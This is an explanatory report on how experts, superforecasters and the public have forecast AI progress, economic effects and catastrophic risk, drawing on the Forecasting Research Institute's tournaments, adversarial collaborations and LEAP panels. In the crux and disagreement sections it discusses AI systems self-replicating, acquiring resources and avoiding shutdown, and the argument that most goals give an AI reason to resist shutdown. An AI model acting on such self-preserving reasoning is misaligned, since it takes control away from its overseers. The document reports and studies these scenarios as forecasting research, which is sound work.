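The clearest failure was on AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the probabilities each group had assigned to the results AI systems later achieved on four questions. Three were about scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI: MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on dozens of academic and professional subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text). The fourth was about a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AI systems achieved this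 in July 2025.

| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. On each of the four questions, the experts had given the actual result two to four times as much probability as the superforecasters had. These results are better treated as one large surprise than as four separate ones, because faster progress in language models would raise all four. Together they therefore favour the experts by much less than the roughly 65 to 1 that four independent results would give.

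The experts did worse on climate technology. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

On both subjects, specialists expected faster technological change in their own field than the superforecasters did. This made their forecasts more accurate than the superforecasters' on AI but less accurate on climate technology. The AI results may therefore partly reflect specialists' general optimism about their own technology, which happened to be right about AI.

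Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts answering within their own field were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that was not statistically significant. Educated members of the public did far worse, at 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, roughly the gap between the 50th percentile and the 3rd.

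Yet individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. Many of the questions suited these rules because they were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly.

The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts. There is weak evidence that the median was also more accurate than predicting no change, but it did not beat extending the trend. On the AI questions, most forecasters seem to have erred in the same direction, so combining their forecasts could not correct the error.

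### Whom to trust on extinction

The institute found that participants' short-run accuracy had close to zero correlation with their estimates of every long-run risk it examined, and none of the correlations was statistically significant. When it divided participants into four groups by accuracy, the most accurate were not consistently more or less worried. If they had been, their views on long-run risk might have deserved extra weight.

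Accuracy could still be relevant to judging extinction risk. Even with all 169 participants, an observed correlation of zero would be compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about -0.15 to 0.15. Thirty-eight questions, many of them unrelated to AI, are also a noisy measure of forecasting skill, and noise tends to hide a real relationship.

The short-run questions could not have separated the two sides well in any case. Before the results were in, Karger compared the third of participants most worried about AI with the third least worried and found their short-run forecasts hardly differed. Someone who expects AI progress to accelerate for decades and someone who expects it to level off may predict about the same score for next year. The questions also left out much of the disagreement, such as whether governments would regulate dangerous systems and whether researchers could make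 AI safe.

Better reciprocal scores seem to go with lower estimates. The top-scoring fifth of superforecasters gave a median probability of 0.088% for human extinction from AI by 2100, compared with 0.38% for all superforecasters. The top-scoring fifth of AI experts gave 0.24%, compared with 3% for all AI experts, although that fifth was only five people.

But a high score may have little to do with knowledge of AI. Superforecasters outscored experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, and the two groups predicted experts about equally well. Hadshar notes that superforecasters are a fairly small community whose members have discussed forecasts with each other a lot. People also tend to assume that others think as they do, so an expert with a low estimate could predict the superforecasters' low estimates without special insight.

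The best reason to trust the superforecasters is their record on geopolitical questions, but most of those questions resolved within about two years, and little research exists on whether anyone can forecast very unlikely events accurately. This is hard to test because an event given a 1% chance and one given a one-in-a-million chance will both usually fail to happen. A separate survey of the public found that the format of the question can change estimates of unlikely events by several orders of magnitude.

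The experts know more about AI than the superforecasters and have made smaller errors on the AI questions so far. But people who already think AI is dangerous are more likely to study its risks, so the experts' concern may partly explain why they became experts. Selection could also have narrowed the gap between the two groups. Karger suggested that the most worried experts might have been too busy trying to reduce the risks to join a long tournament. Three superforecasters told him they would not take part because they thought the experts were simply wrong, so the superforecasters who did join may have been more worried than most.

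Clancy's conclusions about the value of science depend heavily on which group's forecasts he uses. Karger advises people in this position to try both sets of forecasts and to be less confident in any decision that changes between them. This is sensible, but the right number could still fall outside the range between the two medians, because both groups could err in the same direction, as they did when they underestimated AI progress.

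If AI has not caused human extinction by 2100, that will be only very slight evidence for the superforecasters, who put the chance of avoiding it at 99.62%, over the AI experts, who put it at 97%.

The next set of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Domain experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. If he has, the result will favour the experts by nine to one, but if he hasn't, it will barely distinguish the two groups, since the experts gave that outcome 91% and the superforecasters 99%.

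## Adversarial collaborations on AI risk

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together on questions or tests that could distinguish between their views. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman promoted the method as an alternative to the usual exchange of critique, reply and rejoinder in journals. Under the rules he published with two colleagues in 2001, the rivals design a study together. Each says in advance which results would change their mind and how they would interpret unwelcome results. A neutral arbiter controls the data and records these statements so that nobody can revise them later.

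One such test, which *Nature* published in 2025, compared two theories of consciousness. Supporters of each theory agreed beforehand what brain activity it predicted while people looked at images, and the Cogitate Consortium then studied 256 people. One theory predicted lasting synchrony between areas at the back of the brain while an image was visible. The other predicted a burst of activity towards the front when the image disappeared as well as when it appeared. The researchers found little sign of either, although some of each theory's other predictions succeeded. However, *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, from a different collaboration, warns that looking for experiments on which every theory makes a prediction can lead rivals to test peripheral claims.

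Participants seldom give up their original theory. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) asked 29 scholars from 13 projects whether they or their adversaries had shifted their beliefs. About 34% reported a shift, 24% reported none and 41% said it was complicated. Some in the last group said they had learned when each side's theory holds.

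### The 2023 project on AI risk

The Forecasting Research Institute applied adversarial collaboration to AI risk in April and May 2023, after superforecasters and AI experts had ended its 2022 tournament with widely different forecasts. Because no experiment can test whether AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100, participants looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their forecasts. Most of these had to be answerable by 2030. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the project and was published in *Risk Analysis* in 2025.

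The institute recruited 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI. The sceptics had all taken part in the tournament, where they put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% and explained their reasoning well. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. To find the concerned group, the institute asked staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, and then searched more widely among AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew about AI. It chose people it expected to put the risk above 10%.

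The main question was whether AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, the population stays below one million or world output stays below $1 trillion a year.

Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants debated on an online forum, and every two weeks each had a video call with someone from the other side, usually with a moderator. They summarised each other's views before looking for cruxes. The sceptics also read recommended material on AI risk, and most attended question sessions with experts who worked on it.

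| | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned participants | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

The medians moved slightly closer together, but argument may not have been the reason. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised theirs. Three of the six cited the growing response to AI from policymakers and the public after OpenAI released GPT-4 that March. Only one cited a better understanding of a relevant fact, which was how often other species had died out after humans appeared.

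Misunderstanding probably explains little of the gap between the two groups, although some readers of the tournament's results had suspected that they didn't understand each other. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked participants for the best arguments on each side at the end of the 2023 project, the two groups gave similar lists. The exercise can't rule out misunderstanding entirely, because a commenter on the institute's summary noticed that the sceptics had left out the first argument on the concerned group's own list, that humanity will survive only if many things go right.

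### How to measure the value of a crux

A good crux needs an uncertain answer that would change someone's forecast substantially. Rosenberg and colleagues combine these two requirements in a measure called the "value of information". Suppose that p is a person's current probability of catastrophe and c is the probability that the crux turns out to be true. The value is

c × D(yes) + (1 − c) × D(no)

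Here D measures how far an answer would move the forecast from p to a new probability q:

D = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

D is zero if the forecast doesn't change. The most valuable possible crux would reveal for certain whether the catastrophe will happen, and its value is −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p). Dividing by this maximum makes it easier to compare people who start from very different probabilities.

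In this invented example, a concerned forecaster and a sceptic consider the same crux.

| | Chance of yes | Forecast now | Forecast if yes | Forecast if no | Share of maximum value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned forecaster | 50% | 20% | 30% | 10% | 6.5% |
| Sceptic | 10% | 0.5% | 0.95% | 0.45% | 0.6% |

With base-10 logarithms, the concerned forecaster's D is 0.0122 for a yes and 0.0159 for a no. Each answer has a 50% chance, so the crux is worth the average of the two, 0.0141. That is 6.5% of 0.2173, the maximum for someone at 20%.

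To be consistent, a person's current probability should equal the average of the two later ones, weighted by how likely they think each answer is. For the sceptic, that average is 0.1 × 0.95% + 0.9 × 0.45% = 0.5%. This rule limits the chance sceptics can assign to a large increase in their forecast. Someone at 0.1%, for example, can't consistently assign more than a 10% chance to learning something that would raise their forecast to 1%.

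A second measure, the "value of discrimination", estimates whether an answer would bring two people closer together. In the example, the current gap of 19.5 percentage points would grow to 29.05 after a yes and shrink to 9.55 after a no. To weight these outcomes, Rosenberg and colleagues take the geometric mean of the two people's odds of a yes. Those odds are 1 to 1 and 1 to 9, so the mean is 1 to 3, or a 25% probability. The expected gap is then 0.25 × 29.05 + 0.75 × 9.55 = 14.4 points.

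The gap narrows in this calculation because the two forecasters disagree about the likely answer. If both had given a yes the same probability, the expected gap would have stayed the same, since each person's current forecast is already the average of their later ones. A crux can therefore be informative to both sides without being expected to bring them together. (The project measured the gap with logarithms, so its results can differ somewhat from a calculation in percentage points.)

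### The cruxes that participants found

Participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas. The organisers turned the most promising into 33 questions, on which people spent about ten minutes each, and asked for about an hour's work on each of four questions.

The best crux for reducing disagreement was whether METR, or a similar group, would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could plan how to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down "in the wild". The median concerned participant gave this a 25% chance and the median sceptic 1%. This question was expected to reduce disagreement the most for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant.

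The pair in the middle of the ranking were 22.7 points apart, with the sceptic at 0.2% and the concerned participant at 22.9%. The gap would grow to about 30 points if METR found these abilities and fall to 19.2 if it didn't. Rosenberg and colleagues report an expected reduction of 5.35%, or 1.2 points, but weighting the two outcomes directly gives about 1.0 point, or 4.5%. They seem to have applied the percentage from their logarithmic measure to the gap in points. Either way, about 95% of the disagreement would remain.

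Most of the expected reduction comes from the possibility that METR finds nothing, which would reassure the concerned side. If METR did find these abilities, the median sceptic would raise their forecast from 0.1% to 1%. But sceptics thought such a finding so unlikely that it contributed little to the expected change.

For each group, the most informative question due to resolve by 2030 was whether people it trusted would change their minds. The median concerned participant's estimate of the risk would drop to 6% if at least three of five named alignment researchers halved theirs. (Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend.) The same news would not move the median sceptic, whose estimate would rise to 1% if the median superforecaster's reached 5%. Participants probably saw such a change of mind as a sign that new evidence had appeared, but these questions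 do not show what evidence would persuade either group.

Some popular topics turned out to be poor cruxes. For the median participant on both sides, it made no difference whether US economic growth averaged at least 4% a year until 2030, or whether the government required companies to test AI systems before deploying them.

Much faster economic growth mattered more, but participants disagreed about what it would mean. They estimated the chance that, in some year before 2070, world output would rise at least 15% above its previous peak. The median estimate was 43% among the concerned participants and 2% among the sceptics. Ten participants said such growth would raise their estimate of the risk, eight said it would lower it and four said it would make no difference. Some thought it would show that people could control very powerful AI, while others saw it as a sign that dangerous AI was coming,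 so the two sides could disagree even more if it happened.

### What both camps accepted

Both camps expected powerful AI this century. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields of mental work, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. The camps also gave similar answers about a broad set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years: extinction caused by AI, the loss of half the population, and a fall in people's average life rating to below 4 out of 10.

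| When one of these outcomes first occurs | Concerned median | Sceptical median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

Two changes to the question brought the answers closer. The concerned group's median probability of existential catastrophe by 2100 was more than 150 times the sceptical group's. Including less extreme outcomes reduced the ratio to about five. Extending the period to a thousand years as well reduced it to 1.3, with the concerned group's median at 40% and the sceptical group's at 30% for any of these outcomes.

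The agreement about the next thousand years deserves little weight as a forecast, because nobody has a record of accuracy over such long periods. But it shows that the sceptics did not regard AI as harmless. Several described even a 1% risk as high, and one saw no reason for governments to respond differently to a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity than to a 25% chance.

### What still divided them

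Much of the disagreement was about timing. The concerned group's median estimate for when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics expected some important tasks to still need people long after AI had mastered most mental work, and robots to improve more slowly than software. They also gave a median chance of about 20%, compared with the concerned group's 4%, that powerful AI would exist by 2100 but not be widely used, perhaps because of its cost or a collective decision. Concerned participants thought that AI as capable as a human would speed up further research and could act in the physical world by persuading or paying people.

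The two camps also disagreed about what goals an advanced AI would have. Concerned participants argued that almost any goal gives an AI a reason to acquire resources and avoid being shut down, and that people might get in its way. Sceptics accepted that this was possible but saw no evidence that it was likely. They pointed out that deception and violence have drawbacks, and that an AI trained on human data might learn human values.

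Sceptics stressed how hard it would be to kill everyone, but this explains only part of the gap. When the institute asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the median was still 1% among sceptics and 32% in the other group.

These disputes arose from a difference in how participants reasoned. Sceptics listed the things that would all have to go wrong for humanity to die out, while concerned participants listed those that would all have to go right for it to survive. If either list has five independent items and each has a 50% chance of happening, the chance that all five happen is about 3%. The method can therefore make either extinction or survival look unlikely, depending on which the forecaster treats as the default.

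One commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary suggested that the concerned side uses long theoretical arguments because it is predicting a break with history, whereas sceptics can point to the past. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that an argument's failure to persuade people chosen for their accuracy is a strong sign that it is weak. The reply has some merit, but the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament predicted AI progress less accurately than the experts did.

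### How much the project can show

With 11 people in each group, a few different recruits could have changed the results. Rosenberg and colleagues tested this by repeatedly resampling their participants. The concerned group's top few cruxes kept their ranks, but the order of most of the sceptics' cruxes was largely noise. Opinions within each group also varied too much for its median to represent a shared view.

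The concerned participants came mostly through one foundation and the effective altruism community around it. They had probably read many of the same arguments, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among 11 independent analysts would be. Only two of the sceptics were domain experts, so the project could not establish how AI researchers who doubt the risk would have argued or changed their minds. Because the institute picked both groups for their opposing views, their medians do not show what experts in general believe.

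The institute also gave the sceptics extra reading and expert sessions on the case for concern, and the sceptics spent more than twice as long on the project as the concerned group. The result is therefore evidence that more exposure to these arguments doesn't persuade sceptics, but it is weaker evidence that the concerned group would resist an equally thorough sceptical case.

The conditional forecasts behind the crux values were also unstable. One question was about two AI-caused disasters by 2030, the second larger than the first. After about ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant put the risk of existential catastrophe at 37% if both occurred. After about an hour on nearly the same question, the median was 17%. People may also be poor at predicting their own reactions. Concerned participants expected new AI policies to change their forecasts only slightly, yet three of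 them lowered their estimates during the project because of the growing political response.

Participants could also interpret the same crux differently. A sceptic asked to imagine an AI resisting shutdown may picture a harmless technicality, while a concerned participant pictures an AI defying a government. They might then expect to update differently, even though they would react the same way to the same event. Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's post found some of the wording confusing, and one thought part of the METR question set a much harder condition than the rest.

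The forecasts also date from 2023, when GPT-4 was new and AI agents could not yet complete tasks that take people several hours. The sceptics said that demonstrations of dangerous abilities would change their minds more than theory would, so they might give different forecasts after seeing later systems.

### A crux that can resolve early

Most of the cruxes run until 2030, and before then they can usually resolve only as yes. One is whether AI will be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture, a remaining problem from David Hilbert's 1900 list, or an unsolved Millennium Prize problem. Under the project's rules, it resolves as yes only if a panel of experts confirms that the key pieces of the solution came from an AI system.

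The median sceptic gave AI a 20% chance of solving one of the most famous problems in mathematics, and the median concerned participant gave it 10%, so a solution would favour the sceptics' forecast. But neither side thought the result would reveal much about risk. The concerned participants' median risk estimate was 20% if AI solved such a problem and about 24% if it didn't, while the sceptics' was 0.12% if it did and 0.10% if it didn't. If participants react as they predicted, a solution would hardly affect their disagreement.

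### The joint statement of November 2025

Two other groups with opposing views tried to write down what they agreed on. In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and their colleagues published *AI 2027*, which predicts that AI will transform the world within a decade, with progress accelerating once AI automates AI research. In the same month, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan published *AI as Normal Technology*, which predicts gradual economic growth of the kind earlier inventions brought. That November, authors from both sides published a joint essay, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025).

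They agreed that AI would have an economic impact comparable to the internet's, but that it could keep failing at routine real-world tasks, and remain unsuitable where errors are unacceptable, until at least 2029. Kapoor and the other authors also agreed that alignment is an unsolved problem, so safety can't depend only on how developers train their models. From this they drew several recommendations:

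- AI should not control critical systems autonomously.
- Developers should be transparent and accept independent audits.
- Governments should build the capacity to track AI development.
- Nobody should let AI improve itself repeatedly without monitoring.
- The economy should still be able to adopt AI where it is useful.

The agreement on policy is more surprising than the forecasts, because people who expect slow change might see little need for precautions. It suggests that some decisions can be made before the dispute about speed is settled. But the authors wrote the text together, so they negotiated their agreement rather than reaching it independently. It is also less precise than the 2023 project's forecasts, since two people can endorse independent audits while disagreeing about who should carry them out and what should happen when a model fails one.

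The largest question left open was whether AI will soon begin to improve itself rapidly. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the *AI 2027* side, calls the disagreement "paradigmatic". It predicts that a loop of self-improvement will begin within two to ten years and produce models so capable that arguments about what AI can't do will no longer apply. Kapoor and Narayanan's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* likewise explains why a middle ground is hard to find, and says that people committed to one worldview struggle to understand another.

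The joint forecasts offer little help in deciding which side is right before 2029. Both sides accept that AI may still fail at ordinary tasks until then, so such failures would not count much against either. A better test would be evidence that AI had started to speed up its own development, or had automated most AI research without a large jump in ability.

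## Repeated expert panels in 2025 and 2026

The 2022 tournament and the 2023 adversarial collaboration each recorded what people believed over a few months. In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran both, began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys the same people every month to see whether their views change and how accurate they prove. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes how the institute built the panel and reports the first three surveys, or waves.

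### Who takes part

In those three waves, 339 experts completed at least one survey. They were 119 AI policy researchers, 76 computer scientists, 76 employees of AI companies and 68 economists. The institute looked for people whom a government might consult, such as highly cited researchers, economists who study technology and technical staff at leading AI companies. About 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the American public answer the same questions. The members of the public are unusually diligent because the institute recruited them from highly engaged participants in its earlier studies.

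About 7% of the roughly 4,000 experts on the institute's lists completed a survey. Of the respondents, 28% had ties to effective altruism, compared with 14% of the people originally invited, and 8% worked at top AI labs, compared with 18% of those invited. Murphy and colleagues weighted the answers to correct these proportions, and the results barely changed. This suggests that the differences they measured had little effect, but weighting can't correct for traits they didn't measure, such as an expert's willingness to make numerical forecasts.

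Panellists receive background data and precise rules for deciding each answer, and for questions that resolve soon, their pay depends partly on accuracy. The median expert spent 44 minutes on a survey, and the median superforecaster spent 90. For many quantities, each person gives a low, a middle and a high estimate. The low estimate is the 25th percentile, meaning the person sees a one-in-four chance that the result will fall below it.

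### Differences between groups and within them

On most questions, the experts expected faster change than the public did. The median expert predicted that generative AI would assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, up from about 4% in late 2024, while the median member of the public predicted 10%. On FrontierMath, a benchmark of problems that might take a doctoral student in mathematics several days, the experts' median forecast for the best AI score by 2030 was 75%, and the public's was 50%. Superforecasters were usually close to the experts or slightly below them. The four kinds of expert gave similar forecasts, and the differences between them were rarely statistically significant.

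The predictions of experts and the public also overlap heavily. The comparison by Murphy and colleagues implies that a randomly chosen expert would predict faster progress than a randomly chosen member of the public about 58% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

Experts often disagreed much more with one another. The Millennium Prize problems are seven famous mathematical problems, only one of which had been solved at the time of the survey. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve another by 2040. A quarter of experts put the chance above 81%, and another quarter below 30%. A quarter also expected AI-discovered drugs to earn most of the revenue from newly approved American drugs in 2040, while another quarter expected less than 10%.

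Across all the questions that let people express uncertainty, differences between forecasters accounted for 51% of the total variation and each forecaster's own uncertainty for the other 49%. The spread of the experts' middle estimates therefore leaves out about half of the variation.

### How views changed between 2025 and 2026

In Wave 8, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the institute repeated a first-wave question about AI's impact on society by 2040. Panellists assigned probabilities to the levels of a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is for a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, level 8 is for a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is for a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. The rise of humans is at level 10.

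The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that experts gave average probabilities of 35% to level 8, 24% to level 9 and 11% to level 10. Superforecasters' averages were almost the same. The table compares the average expected level among people who answered both times, so newcomers to the panel can't have caused the change.

| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
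|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The superforecasters moved most and closed about half of their gap with the experts. Individual forecasts shifted more than the averages did, with about 15% of participants raising theirs by more than one level and 11% lowering theirs by more than one. Because the levels are labels rather than measurements, a rise of 0.2 shows the direction of change more clearly than its size.

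The institute also asked about AGI. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. Panellists estimated the chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the year this would happen if it did. The median chance was 80% among both experts and superforecasters. Assuming such agreement, the experts' median year was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047.

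The experts' median answers were an 80% chance that AGI arrives this century and, if it does, a 50% chance that it arrives by 2050. Someone who gave both answers would see a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (80% × 50%) and would not reach 50% until about 2058. The typical expert was also very unsure of the date, giving a one-in-four chance by 2039 and a three-in-four chance by 2065, again assuming that AGI arrives this century.

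The superforecasters' median date for advanced AI was 14 years later than the experts' in the 2022 tournament, but three years earlier in Wave 8. The two surveys defined the technology differently and recruited different experts, so the comparison can't show how much anyone's opinion changed, but the earlier gap between the groups on timing had gone.

Panellists also forecast METR's time horizons, which measure the length of software tasks that an AI can complete at a given success rate. The longest horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median forecasts for the end of 2026 were 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. The groups agreed much less about when the horizon would reach eight hours, with medians of 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2037 among the public.

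The experts' two medians fit poorly with past growth. Going from 3.4 hours to eight requires about 1.2 doublings, or less than nine months even at METR's original, slower pace of one doubling every seven months. An expert who held both views would have had to expect a sharp slowdown in 2027.

### Risks and benefits under slow and rapid progress

In Wave 9, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause at least $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a median of 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. Experts and superforecasters thought that such an event, if it occurs, is as likely as not to happen by 2035. They most often expected it to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks.

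Although the public's estimate was lower, the public was less optimistic about AI in general. In Wave 8, 42% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 58% of experts and 70% of superforecasters.

For larger risks, panellists made forecasts conditional on slow or rapid AI progress. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers by 2030. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks. An AI catastrophe again meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The last two rows come from Wave 10, held in June and July and described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*. After readers objected, the institute corrected its account of an earlier question about such scenarios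 in *Introducing LEAP*.

| Median expert forecast | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| AI catastrophe by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| AI catastrophe by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI for 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |
| Deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 | 1.65 million | 0.5 million |
| US life expectancy in 2100 | 85 years | 95 years |

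The median expert attributed about 67% of all catastrophic risk this century to AI in the rapid scenario and about 30% in the slow one. Like other conditional forecasts, these estimates do not isolate the effect of faster progress.

The choice of experts also seems to matter. In 2022 the median AI expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 12%, with no assumption about the pace of progress. LEAP's median expert gave 10% even when told to assume rapid progress. LEAP includes many economists and policy researchers, while the 2022 experts had volunteered for a tournament about threats to humanity.

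Panellists expected happiness to respond much less than health. People around the world rated their lives at 5.44 out of 10 on average in 2025, and no group's median forecast exceeded 6.1 in any scenario.

### What economists expect

A separate project, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), examined the economy in more depth. It surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and think tanks, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The survey took about eight hours to complete. As with LEAP, most of the experts contacted did not take part.

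On average, economists gave the slow scenario a 39% chance, a moderate scenario 47%, and the rapid scenario 14%. In the moderate scenario, AI could do almost any freelance software job that would take an experienced person five days. Each participant then forecast the economy, first with no assumption about AI and then for each scenario. The table gives the median forecasts of annual US economic growth, averaged over the five years to 2030 and the five years to 2050.

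| Group | 2030, no assumption | 2030, rapid progress | 2050, no assumption | 2050, rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The groups forecast nearly the same growth for 2030 when they make no assumption about AI, and their forecasts are close to the recent rate of 2.4%. The economists' median is still higher than eight of the nine official and private forecasts that Karger and colleagues compared it with. Economists most often explained the modest figure by noting that electricity and computers took decades to raise productivity.

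Forecasters agree less when they assume rapid progress. For 2030, the middle half of economists' forecasts widened from 2.0–3.0% to 2.9–4.5%. For 2050, the middle half of AI experts' forecasts under rapid progress ran from 3.1% to 10%. Economists expected the share of adults who work or look for work to fall from about 62% to 55% by 2050 if progress was rapid, and to 59% if it was slow.

LEAP's panellists answered a shorter version of the survey in February 2026. The median LEAP economist gave rapid progress a 20% chance, twice the median in the main study, but the two groups' forecasts of its effect on growth by 2030 were similar (3.0% and 3.3%). The panels therefore agreed more closely on how rapid progress would affect growth than on how likely it was. Some of the difference may be due to timing, since many people in the main study had answered months earlier.

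Groups with similar forecasts disagreed on policy. Only 14% of economists supported a government job guarantee, compared with 57% of the public.

### Where the economists' disagreement comes from

Economists can disagree about future growth because they expect different progress in AI or because they expect different effects from the same progress. Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that the dispute over AI and growth was mainly about AI progress. Karger and colleagues tested this by splitting the total variance of the forecasts into parts.

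They began with each economist's 10th, 50th and 90th percentile forecasts, with no assumption about AI and under rapid progress, and fitted a bell curve to each set. They had not collected these percentiles for the slow and moderate scenarios, so they combined the two and worked out what the economist must believe about them. Suppose someone expects growth of 2.5% overall and 3.3% under rapid progress, and gives rapid progress a 14% chance. To be consistent, that person must expect x% otherwise, where

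0.14 × 3.3 + 0.86 × x = 2.5

so x is about 2.4. A similar calculation gives the spread. For up to a fifth of economists' forecasts, depending on the question, it gave an impossible negative variance, and Karger and colleagues left these out.

They then pooled the curves. To draw a growth rate from the pool, one would randomly pick a scenario according to the economists' probabilities, then an economist, and then a growth rate from that economist's curve for the scenario. The total variance of growth rates drawn this way is the sum of the variances from four sources.

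| Source of variance | Growth to 2030 | Share of adults in the labour force, 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about the outcome within a scenario | 78.7% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement about the outcome within a scenario | 16.1% | 39.7% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement about how likely the scenarios are | 0.3% | 0.2% |

Most of the variance in growth comes from individual economists' uncertainty about their own forecasts. Disagreement among them accounts for only 16.4% of the total. Of that, 16.1 percentage points come from disagreement about the effects of a given level of AI progress, and 0.3 from disagreement about AI progress itself.

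The last figure is so small because of how it is calculated. If p is the probability that an economist gives to rapid progress, and d is the difference in pooled average growth between rapid progress and the other scenarios, disagreement about progress contributes

d² × Var(p)

The published results imply that d is about one percentage point and that the standard deviation of p is about 8 points. Disagreement about AI progress therefore produces a standard deviation of only about 0.08 points in expected growth (1 × 0.08), or 0.3% of the total variance (0.0064 of 2.23). By contrast, economists' growth forecasts for the same scenario have a standard deviation of about 0.6 points. Even large disagreements about AI progress would matter little here, because economists on average expect rapid progress to add only about a point to growth.

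The second row may still include some disagreement about AI. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that two people could picture different abilities under the label "rapid", although participants' written explanations suggest that they mostly departed from the description in the same way, by assuming faster progress in mental tasks than in robotics. Combining the slow and moderate scenarios also hides disagreement about which is more likely, but the median growth forecasts for those scenarios, 2.0% and 2.6%, are so close that this disagreement could explain only about two of the 16 points.

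The figures for 2050 are less reliable because the scenarios describe AI in 2030 but not how it develops over the next 20 years. Two economists who assume the same AI in 2030 may expect very different systems in 2050, and the method would count the resulting difference in their forecasts as disagreement about economic effects. This could account for a large part of the 39.7% for the labour force.

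The result for 2030 is strong evidence about the economists in this sample, but it does not settle Cunningham's broader claim, because few participants held views as extreme as those of some AI company leaders. Those leaders and the typical economist may disagree mainly about what AI will be able to do.

### How the forecasts have fared so far

Forecasts of AI progress from this period have mostly been too low. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Todd, a LEAP panellist, also scored his own forecasts. The table combines his comparisons with the Forecasting Research Institute's results, including those from Wave 4 in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

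| Question | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score by 2030 | Experts 75%, public 50% | 94% by September 2026 |
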